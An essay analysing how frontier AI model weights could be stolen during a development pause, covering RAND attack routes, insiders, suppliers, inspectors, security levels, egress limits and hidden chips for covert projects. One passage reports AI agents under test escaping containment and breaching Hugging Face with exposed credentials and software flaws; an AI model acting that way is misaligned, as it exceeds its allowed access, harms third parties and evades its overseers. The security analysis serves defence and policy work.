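A rival laboratory might want a stolen model most of all for AI research. The model could write and correct code, suggest experiments and analyse the results. The laboratory could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, which is called distillation. With the weights, it would not need false accounts to query the model, and it would see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more information than the text alone.

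Unreleased models are especially valuable for this purpose. If a company has a model that makes its researchers five times as productive and uses it only internally, a rival could get the same help only by stealing the model. Companies that stop releasing their best models during a pause but keep using them internally would therefore give rivals a stronger reason to steal.

Even with a good AI assistant, research still needs chips for experiments and training. A laboratory with a fifth of the leader's chips would take about five times as long to complete the same training run.

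Under a one-sided halt, a foreign laboratory could immediately use a stolen model to help develop its next one. An agreement that binds both sides forbids most of the training that such research leads to, so a state that intends to comply would have less use for the model. A state that intends to cheat would have more use for it, because its covert project would have few chips and would need any other advantage it could get. Criminals and states without a frontier programme do little AI research, so the pause hardly changes how useful a stolen model is to them for this purpose.

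### What weights do not contain

A thief can learn something about how the model works from the weights, including its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect). The file does not contain the training data, the settings and order of the training stages, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, or any record of the ideas that failed. The thief can run the model and adjust it, but still has to learn how to build a successor. If the company trained the model on its internal documents, though, the thief could ask it about them, and an intruder who reaches the weights may well take the company's code too.

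*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how this know-how could leak. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some improve the main training run, some improve a model after pretraining, and some help a finished model run faster and give better answers.

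A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain these insights. The experts thought that spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in how a company handles its staff, were highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are opinions, not counts of real thefts, but they are plausible because an important idea may fit into a few sentences, whereas a thief has to move about a terabyte to steal the model in the example. Workshop participants noted that even the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave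 a system, would not prevent such a leak. Larger insights are harder to steal, since some training systems consist of tens of thousands of lines of code.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight does not but can be applied to one model after another. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have made all their later language models much more useful.

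Insights also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Three years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 23. A spy is unlikely to get all the ideas behind such an improvement, and some may work only on very large machines, but even part of the improvement could be worth more than many smuggled chips.

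While development continues, a state with a frontier programme, and with the chips, data and engineers to use what it learns, may want insights into building good models more than it wants weights, which would be out of date within months. A state without a programme could do little with a stolen training method except sell it, so it would want the weights, as would most criminals.

The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, argues that laboratories must protect their algorithmic secrets from the strongest attackers years before they need to protect their weights to the same standard. It says that the models of the time were worth little to a rival, but that laboratories were already developing the ideas behind far more powerful ones. This argument assumes that development continues. If a pause keeps the present weights at the frontier for years, and those weights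 are already dangerous, there is no reason to delay protecting them.

A pause also changes which insights are useful. A compliant state can't openly use a better method for large training runs until the pause ends, though it might collect such methods in case the agreement collapses. Techniques for improving finished models would remain useful if the pause allowed small amounts of further training. These techniques often need so little compute that even a small team with an open-weight model can apply them. A covert project would want both kinds of insight, because better methods could make up for some of the chips it lacks.

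### How many chips a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has tried to estimate how many chips a state could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the plan in July and quoted a supporter who wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

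The agreement would begin with a search for all existing chips. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the search in *Introducing Plan A*. Most AI chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. The group expects the search to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

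The missing 1.5% seems closer to a bad case than a central estimate. In the group's model, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal would have an 80% chance of secretly acquiring between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This assumes the United States carries out its side of the plan well. Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, in which case the hidden chips would be far fewer than 1.5% of the world's.

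In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million, or 0.5% of the roughly half used for AI research. At another point, the group gave a median estimate of 1.5 million chips diverted, before accounting for the chance of detection. The world total is consistent with the group's earlier work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 and growth by a factor of 2.25 a year, which would give 225 million by December 2028. Because the same people made both forecasts, the earlier one is not independent support for the later one.

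Smuggling casts some doubt on the customer records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. According to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an organisation that investigates illicit networks, the trade continues through opaque networks of vendors and resale through other countries.

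If the world's stock grew as AI 2027 projected, it stood at about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 would be nearly 4% of that, more than twice the share that inspectors are assumed to miss. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Futures Project, because inspectors may still find a smuggled chip in a large data centre even if its record ends with a middleman. The smuggled chips will also be old by 2029, when they would make up only about 0.3% of the projected total. Still, they outnumber the 500,000 in the scenario, and China would not need to start a new diversion effort to get them, though much depends on whether it would declare them.

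There is also a dispute about what the hidden chips could achieve. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly, and gain a decisive advantage. Some readers found this odd, since in the same scenario companies racing without an agreement would need only about a year from the start of the pause. The difference in chips explains much of the gap. Half of 200 million chips is 200 times the covert project's 500,000, so the project would need 200 years to match one year of the open race if progress depended on chips alone. The group's estimate of a little over a decade is much shorter because it assumes a lot of help from better methods.

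Other critics think those methods could improve much faster. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they did, even a small fraction of the hidden chips would be enough to build one. Another commenter thinks this is unlikely because they estimate that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Nobody can know in advance how fast algorithms will improve, and this is probably the weakest point in any estimate of how long a covert project would take.

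Some people think the AI Futures Project worries too much. One commenter estimates that if states also agreed to dismantle the factories that make AI chips, spies would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. The commenter also believes that most chips fail after about five years of use, so a project that could not replace them would shrink. A reply on the group's behalf points out that a covert project might matter more in such a world. With 100,000 chips, it would gain little over rivals who are slowly building better models in the open, but it might get far ahead if everyone else had stopped for many years. The AI Futures Project calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess, and its members disagreed about it.

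All these estimates concern a state that wants to build something new. Tracing chips does much less to stop somebody who only wants to run a stolen model, because that takes just one server like the one in the example. If inspectors missed 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents, the 3 million untraced chips would be enough to fill 375,000 such servers.

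## How weights could be taken: intrusion, insiders and suppliers

Limits on chips offer little protection once a thief has the weights. A thief could get them by breaking into the laboratory's computers remotely, winning over an employee, copying them from a partner or customer, or tampering with something the laboratory buys. Nobody has observed a long pause, so its effect on each route must be inferred.

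### Five classes of attacker and 38 routes

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways attackers could steal a model's weights. The team interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. The list includes a method if attackers had used it successfully on a real system, if most experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

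They also divided attacks into five classes according to the people, time and money behind them:

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
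| 4. Standard state operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5. Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of targets |

An insider has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the laboratory's systems. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they can give top priority to only a few targets. A pause that keeps a stolen copy useful for years could make a laboratory's weights one of those targets, if they aren't already. The laboratory would then face an operation with up to 100 times the budget of a standard one.

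The 38 routes fall into nine groups. Four groups, with 15 routes in total, cover ordinary computer security problems: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. A fifth group has five routes specific to AI, such as flaws in the software that runs models. The other four groups are unusual access to data or networks (three routes, such as wiretaps), physical access (seven), suppliers (three), and human intelligence, which means recruiting or coercing people (five).

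The experts scored each route from 1 (barely feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each class of attacker. These are some of the scores:

| Route | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff to obtain their credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Taking a less well protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
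| Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A score of 5 means that one step towards the weights would probably succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. It does not mean that the thief would get the weights, because a frontier laboratory should be a harder target and a thief usually needs several steps. However, each score is for a single operation, and a determined thief can try again.

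At least nine routes score 1 for every attacker below the level of a state and more than 1 for some state operations. (The text of the RAND report gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spying, physical access, suppliers and what the strongest states can do, so the scores for those states are the least reliable.

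The experts also said they were unsure about the routes specific to AI. For example, they gave distillation only 2 out of 5 for a standard state operation. Two years later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Either the experts underestimated distillation, or they were thinking of a much closer copy of a model than the committee was.

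### The record of thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Reuters wrote around the start of October 2026 that few cases were known, which leaves open whether there had been any.

In two well-known leaks, somebody passed on a copy of weights that the developer had already shared. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had put a copy online for anyone to download. In early 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Nevo and colleagues count at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most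 capable of its time. These leaks are good evidence of the danger of sharing copies, but they are little evidence of how well Meta or Mistral guarded the copies they kept.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Nevo and colleagues write that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the laboratory might not know about it. The lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence that nobody has stolen a leading closed model and published it, because somebody would probably have recognised the model.

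The best-known criminal case about stolen AI files concerns designs rather than weights. In January 2026, an American jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty on seven counts of economic espionage, according to PixelMind AI, a small news site. He had taken confidential files about the computing systems on which Google trains and runs its AI models. The case shows that an employee of a leading AI company can take valuable files, though not necessarily weights, which few employees need to copy and which take up far more space than documents.

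In letters published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), members of Congress asked nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, how they detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats. The members also asked whether the companies can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they have a policy of telling the government about threats.

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for information about the companies' defences. Khanna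 warned that China could erase the American lead by stealing one advanced model, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity.

None of the five companies, nor the Chinese embassy in Washington, immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Full replies to Khanna would be valuable because they would include failed attempts, which outsiders almost never hear about. The companies have a fair reason to reply in private, because a list of the attempts they noticed would help attackers work out which ones they missed.

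### Remote intrusion

A remote intruder typically gets into one computer, gains wider permissions, finds the system that holds the weights and sends the file out. Even organisations that spend heavily on security have suffered severe breaches, and Nevo and colleagues give several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft as examples.

A pause mainly gives the intruder time, as it does with other slow thefts. A standard state operation takes about a year, so if substitutes catch up with the targeted model in four months, the operation finishes eight months too late. If a 36-month pause stops substitutes from improving, an operation started on the first day still leaves the thief about two years to use the model.

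This exaggerates the difference for an intruder with lasting access, who can take whichever model is newest. Such an intruder loses only the preparation specific to the old model, such as months spent studying servers that the laboratory has since replaced.

A pause could also make intrusion harder. A laboratory in a race keeps adding servers, moving weights between them and giving new people access. Any of these changes can introduce a mistake, such as a wrong setting or a forgotten copy. If the laboratory stops training, it can change its systems less often, and a very large transfer of data is less likely to have an innocent explanation. But the laboratory would still serve customers and probably continue some research, so some of this activity would continue.

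Criminals depend more on such mistakes than states do, so a pause might well make remote theft harder for criminals. A top-priority state operation scores 5 out of 5 for having many unknown software flaws available at once, and it can wait for years. The extra time seems likely to help that kind of attacker more than a quieter network helps the laboratory, unless the laboratory also uses the time to rebuild its defences.

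### Employees

The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that laboratories should make a major effort to reduce it. An insider may be able to copy the weights directly or help an outsider who already has the skills and money. Threats and bribes each score 4 out of 5 for both criminal groups and standard state operations.

When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's list of routes to algorithmic insights, they added former employees. Former employees can remember ideas but could not memorize a trillion weights, so they are more useful to a weight thief for what they know about how the laboratory works and who has access.

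A pause could affect employees' loyalty by changing their pay, their work and their beliefs. Much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares. Suppose an engineer would lose $10 million in shares if caught stealing, and thinks there is a 50% chance of being caught. The expected loss is $5 million, not counting prison. If a pause halves the value of the shares, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million. In either case, a state with a $10 million budget could cover the loss, but a criminal group with $1 million would have to find somebody with less to lose.

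A company's shares would probably fall if it paused alone, because its competitors would overtake it. If every company paused, each would save the cost of training and no rival could produce a better model, so profits might even rise. The financial argument for expecting more insider theft is therefore much stronger for a one-sided pause than for an international agreement. For most employees, though, fear of prison and loyalty to colleagues probably matter more than the share price.

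A long pause would also leave people who train frontier models with little to do. Their employer could move them to safety research or customer products, as long as it had enough such work. If it dismissed them, they would lose their access, so the risk of theft would be highest between the announcement of the dismissals and their last day. Dismissed staff would also be easier for a foreign laboratory or a covert project to hire, which could spread a great deal of know-how even if no files were stolen.

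A pause could make employees more or less likely to steal weights, depending on their beliefs. Some who joined to build ever more powerful AI might feel betrayed, especially if they thought a rival was cheating. So might those who want the public to have a finished model that the company is withholding. But employees who think the AI race is dangerous could become more loyal to a company that stopped, and less willing to help anyone restart the race.

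Placing a spy in a job is almost entirely a method for states. It scores 1 for criminal groups, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. It is slow, but that matters less when the weights keep their value. A laboratory that has stopped training will probably have fewer research jobs for a spy to apply for. However, a company that uses the pause to improve its security has to recruit people to work on the systems that guard the weights, and it may vet them less carefully if it hires in a hurry.

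### Partners and customers

A thief may not need to enter the laboratory if a copy of the weights exists elsewhere. AI companies run models in cloud providers' data centres, and may give copies to government agencies, outside testers or large customers that want to run the model on their own machines. Standard and top-priority state operations both score 5 out of 5 for taking a less well protected copy, and criminal groups score 3.

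When developers are racing to build better models, old copies of weights gradually become harmless. Mistral's chief executive described the leaked model as an old one, which presumably made the leak matter less to the company. During a pause, a copy that a partner received two years ago and forgot to delete may still be at the frontier. Every copy that left the laboratory before the pause would therefore need protection until the pause ended, even at organisations that had lost interest in the model.

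The number of copies might also grow. A company that can't offer its customers a better model might try to earn more from the existing one by letting more of them host it. A government might want its own copy in case the company failed or moved abroad. But a company worried about theft could instead take copies back. That would be easiest for a model it had never released, since few partners would have a copy.

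### Suppliers

Laboratories get chips, network devices and building systems from other companies, and AI software includes a large amount of free code that volunteers maintain. An attacker who tampers with one of these products may get inside a laboratory without attacking it directly. The experts gave this route 4 out of 5 for criminal groups and 5 for states, whether the attacker uses equipment and services or outside code.

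Hardware and software differ in who can attack them. Participants in RAND's later workshop on algorithmic insights thought that tampering with hardware was much harder for weaker attackers, because it requires physical access, connections to a manufacturer or a long presence in the right place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attacks through shared software as nearly universal, because so much AI development relies on open-source code. Both assessments concern algorithmic insights, but laboratories use much of the same equipment and code to handle weights.

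A training pause would probably reduce purchases of new servers, which would give attackers fewer deliveries to tamper with. A pause that also limited chips would reduce purchases further. But a device tampered with before the pause might stay in use longer, because the laboratory would have less reason to replace it. The laboratory would still have to install software updates, since skipping them would leave known flaws unpatched.

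A long pause also gives attackers time for hardware attacks, which are slow. The attacker has to tamper with a product, wait for the laboratory to buy and install it, and hope that it ends up near the weights. This works only if the laboratory keeps buying hardware during the pause.

### Inspectors

An international pause would bring in inspectors, who are hardly relevant to a voluntary halt by one company. States would want to check that their rivals had stopped training, and some checks would require inspectors to enter data centres or examine records. Twenty inspectors might be few compared with a laboratory's staff, but some would work for, or answer to, the state most likely to want the weights.

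Most checks do not require inspectors to read the weights. They could count chips or measure electricity use from outside the secure systems. To check that a company had not trained an existing model further, they could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights file with one from an earlier visit. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any of the weights change. It reveals practically nothing about the weights, but somebody has to compute it on a machine that holds the file and that both sides trust.

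*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes special hardware that would hold weights and control access to them. It says states could use such hardware to verify each other's commitments about who may use a model. It also counts protecting weights against the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, so negotiators should not assume that the hardware will be ready when they need it.

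Monitoring equipment is a supplier risk too. If an agreement required a sensor in every large data centre, each laboratory would have to install a device its rival had designed or at least approved. The two sides could reduce the danger by building the device together and keeping it away from the machines that hold the weights. Inspectors might improve security, since outsiders may notice bad habits that staff have stopped seeing. On balance, inspectors probably raise the risk of theft somewhat, but without them each side would have more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

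### Attackers with AI models

RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024, when people still did nearly all the work of hacking. In a later essay for IFP, an American think tank, some of the same researchers expect AI models to make attackers who have fewer resources more capable.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Anthropic assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used the company's AI to conduct a largely autonomous cyberattack. Anthropic could see what the group was doing because the group used Anthropic's own service. An attacker with an open-weight model would not risk being seen in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months at cyber tasks, which suggests that such an attacker would give up fairly little ability by using one.

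The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives an idea of what models can do with little human help. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test its models' hacking ability. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that, after escaping from the test, the models combined publicly exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to download four private collections of code between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

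Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. They also report that in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the open internet. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The agents took code, not the weights of a frontier model. Still, RAND lists both exposed credentials and software flaws as routes to weights, and the attack was over long before OpenAI noticed it. The escape also showed that data could leave OpenAI's research systems in a way the company had not intended. A human intruder might be able to use such an opening too, although moving a terabyte of weights would be much more conspicuous than moving some code.

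AI assistance could bring criminals' capabilities closer to those of states. A standard state operation uses 100 people for a year, or 100 person-years of work, while a criminal group of ten people working for six months can supply 5. If AI agents did 95% of the work in an operation of that size, the group could do the rest. It would still lack the state's legal protection, access to communication networks and ability to place spies. AI assistance should therefore make criminals more dangerous as remote intruders long before it makes them equal to an intelligence service.

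If a pause also stopped open-weight models from improving, attackers would have to use the current ones, plus whatever they gained from better software and more chips. If only the leading laboratories paused, open-weight models would catch up at hacking within months, and the laboratories would lose the head start their own models now give them in finding flaws. Once open-weight models had caught up, though, there would be much less reason to steal the laboratories' weights.

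## How well laboratories protect their weights, and how risk adds up over a long pause

Security that keeps out a criminal group may not keep out an intelligence service. RAND therefore paired its five classes of attacker with five security levels. A laboratory at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop attackers up to class 3. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

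| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, access controls and logs, standard security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, encryption whenever they move, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for the weights, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, joint approval of sensitive actions, a programme to detect disloyal staff |
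| SL4 | Standard state operations | Isolated storage, egress limits built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use, practice thefts |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A completely separate network, supervision of everybody who enters, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret government information |

The upper levels are far more demanding than the lower ones. Nevo and colleagues ask for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of enough undisclosed software flaws to get through several layers. From SL4 upwards, they want hardware, rather than ordinary software, to enforce the most important checks. They also want confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts they interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this would help,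 though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

SL2 does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks for a laboratory at that level. SL3 reduces insider risk mainly by cutting the number of people who can access the weights. Some of the experts thought a laboratory could not be secure unless it cut that number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

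Strong protection in one area does not make up for weak protection in another. If a laboratory guards its main servers heavily but forgets a copy of the weights on a test machine, a thief can take that copy.

Even a system that meets SL5 might not stop a top-priority state operation, because the definition requires only that somebody could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that no laboratory could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Their experts disagreed most about the top two levels, with views ranging from the belief that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

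### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, completed a first draft standard for the highest security level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, and leaves most other controls to existing standards for high-security systems. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but their companies have not necessarily endorsed the draft.

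Under the draft, a laboratory would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights there, in sealed-off systems called weight enclaves. Training, inference and anything else that needs direct access to the weights would happen inside these enclaves. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it. Staff could move larger amounts only on encrypted drives.

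Only software that the laboratory had tested and digitally signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write and run new code there. Researchers could still experiment elsewhere on the isolated network and send requests to the model in the enclave.

The building would resemble a government facility for classified work. It would have walls that block sound and radio signals, no ordinary windows, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Two people with the company's highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times and escort anyone without it. Two people would also have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights.

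The chips are harder to provide. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or physically attacks the hardware. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to stop physical attacks.

A laboratory that followed the draft could not sell online access to the protected model, because the network has no public part. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights through the connection. During a pause, the best existing model may also be the company's main source of income. SL5 therefore suits a withheld model, or one that only the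 company's staff use, much better than a commercial one.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between facilities against the strongest states.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company wanted to stop most criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and disloyal employees, but only those state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This list of attackers is close to SL3's. The same evaluation criticised Anthropic for setting no measurable target for the security of the weights.

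Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It also promises ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and announced in April that it had started this research. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

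As part of this recommendation, Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. That is reasonable if the main danger is that a careless developer gets the model. During an international pause, though, a state could sign the agreement and still want a rival's weights for a covert project. A laboratory that lowered its guard against other signatories might make such cheating easier.

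Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, only authorised staff can access the weights of unreleased models. The company monitors access and limits its rate, screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts what a running model can send out. It also has outsiders test its security and certify that it meets common commercial standards. Such certificates show that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but they are weak evidence that it could stop an intelligence service from stealing weights.

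OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of danger, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about that version, faults the company for not naming the attackers it planned to withstand and for having no goal of making SL5 possible. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical for hacking (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios.

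Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. For misuse risks, the framework now requires "Security Level 2+", meaning SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The previous version required Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

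Anthropic and Google aim to protect their current models at roughly the level needed to stop criminals and insiders. OpenAI's promises are harder to place on the security-level scale, but several of its controls resemble those in SL3. None of the three companies promises protection against a state operation given top priority.

Written promises are also weak evidence of how well the controls work. Restricting outgoing connections is one of OpenAI's standard controls, yet its models reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. That is a reason to doubt a control until someone has tested it by attacking it.

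### What outsiders estimate

In the February talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. He had left Anthropic's security team about two years earlier. He gave Lapsus$ as an example of the attackers SL3 should stop. The group, made up largely of teenagers, had stolen data from Nvidia by tricking people into giving them access.

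The second estimate came from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk about protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier laboratories at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4 and some were much further behind.

The two estimates, made 15 months apart, are almost the same. Both are too rough to show a trend, though the laboratories may have improved slowly. Both speakers also campaign for better security. Their estimates predate the improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, so the leading laboratories may well have become more secure since. However, Anthropic's decision in autumn 2026 to delay a training run and strengthen its defences suggests that the company did not think its security work was finished.

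Ladish said that, according to RAND's work, some of the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years. He did not know whether this was right and hoped somebody would find a faster way. Five years from his talk would be early 2029, which fits the SL5 Task Force's goal of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because the task force builds on the same RAND report.

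The task force wants laboratories to be able by then to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. If the preparations were complete at the start of 2028, a laboratory that decided at once would reach SL5 in the middle of that year. A three-year pause that began in January 2027 would then be half over, and the most valuable time for a theft would have passed.

### How egress limits slow a theft

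Even a thief who has broken into the right server still has to get a very large file out of the building. An egress limit can make this take years:

| Egress limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 58 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 4 months | 19 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3 years | 16 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the full limit day and night. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compressing the weights can shorten the times.

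A published summary of Edher (2026), *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, a talk by an Anthropic security engineer, describes how the company protects its model weights. The method works because a model's answers take up much less space than its weights, which are several terabytes, while legitimate traffic runs at only megabytes a second. Anthropic uses this approach because completely cutting off its systems would make remote research impractical.

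A pause weakens the protection from an egress limit. If substitutes catch up with a model after four months, a theft that takes three years is worthless. If a ten-year pause stops substitutes from improving, a thief who starts on the first day gets the complete file after about three years and two months and can use it for almost seven more years. In the terms used earlier, that copy yields about 82 gap-months, compared with 2 for an instant theft under continued development. In a three-year pause, the same theft would finish two months too late and yield almost nothing.

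A laboratory could respond by tightening the limit. At about 95 kilobytes a second, stealing one terabyte would take four months. For the theft to take ten years, the limit would have to be about 3 kilobytes a second, 30 times lower. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to set the limit so that a theft would take unacceptably long, and laboratories should account for the expected length of the pause when they do so.

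It would be hard to sell access to the model under such a low limit. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, the example server that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out 4 kilobytes a second, which is more than the limit allows. A service with 1,000 such servers would send 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in three days. A thief couldn't use all of that without cutting off the customers, so a real theft would take longer. If only the company's researchers use the model, staff could leave long outputs inside the enclave and send out only short results.

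This difference may partly explain a dispute among RAND's experts. Some thought output limits were an extremely useful defence that would do little to disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so they work only when combined with physical security and checks on staff.

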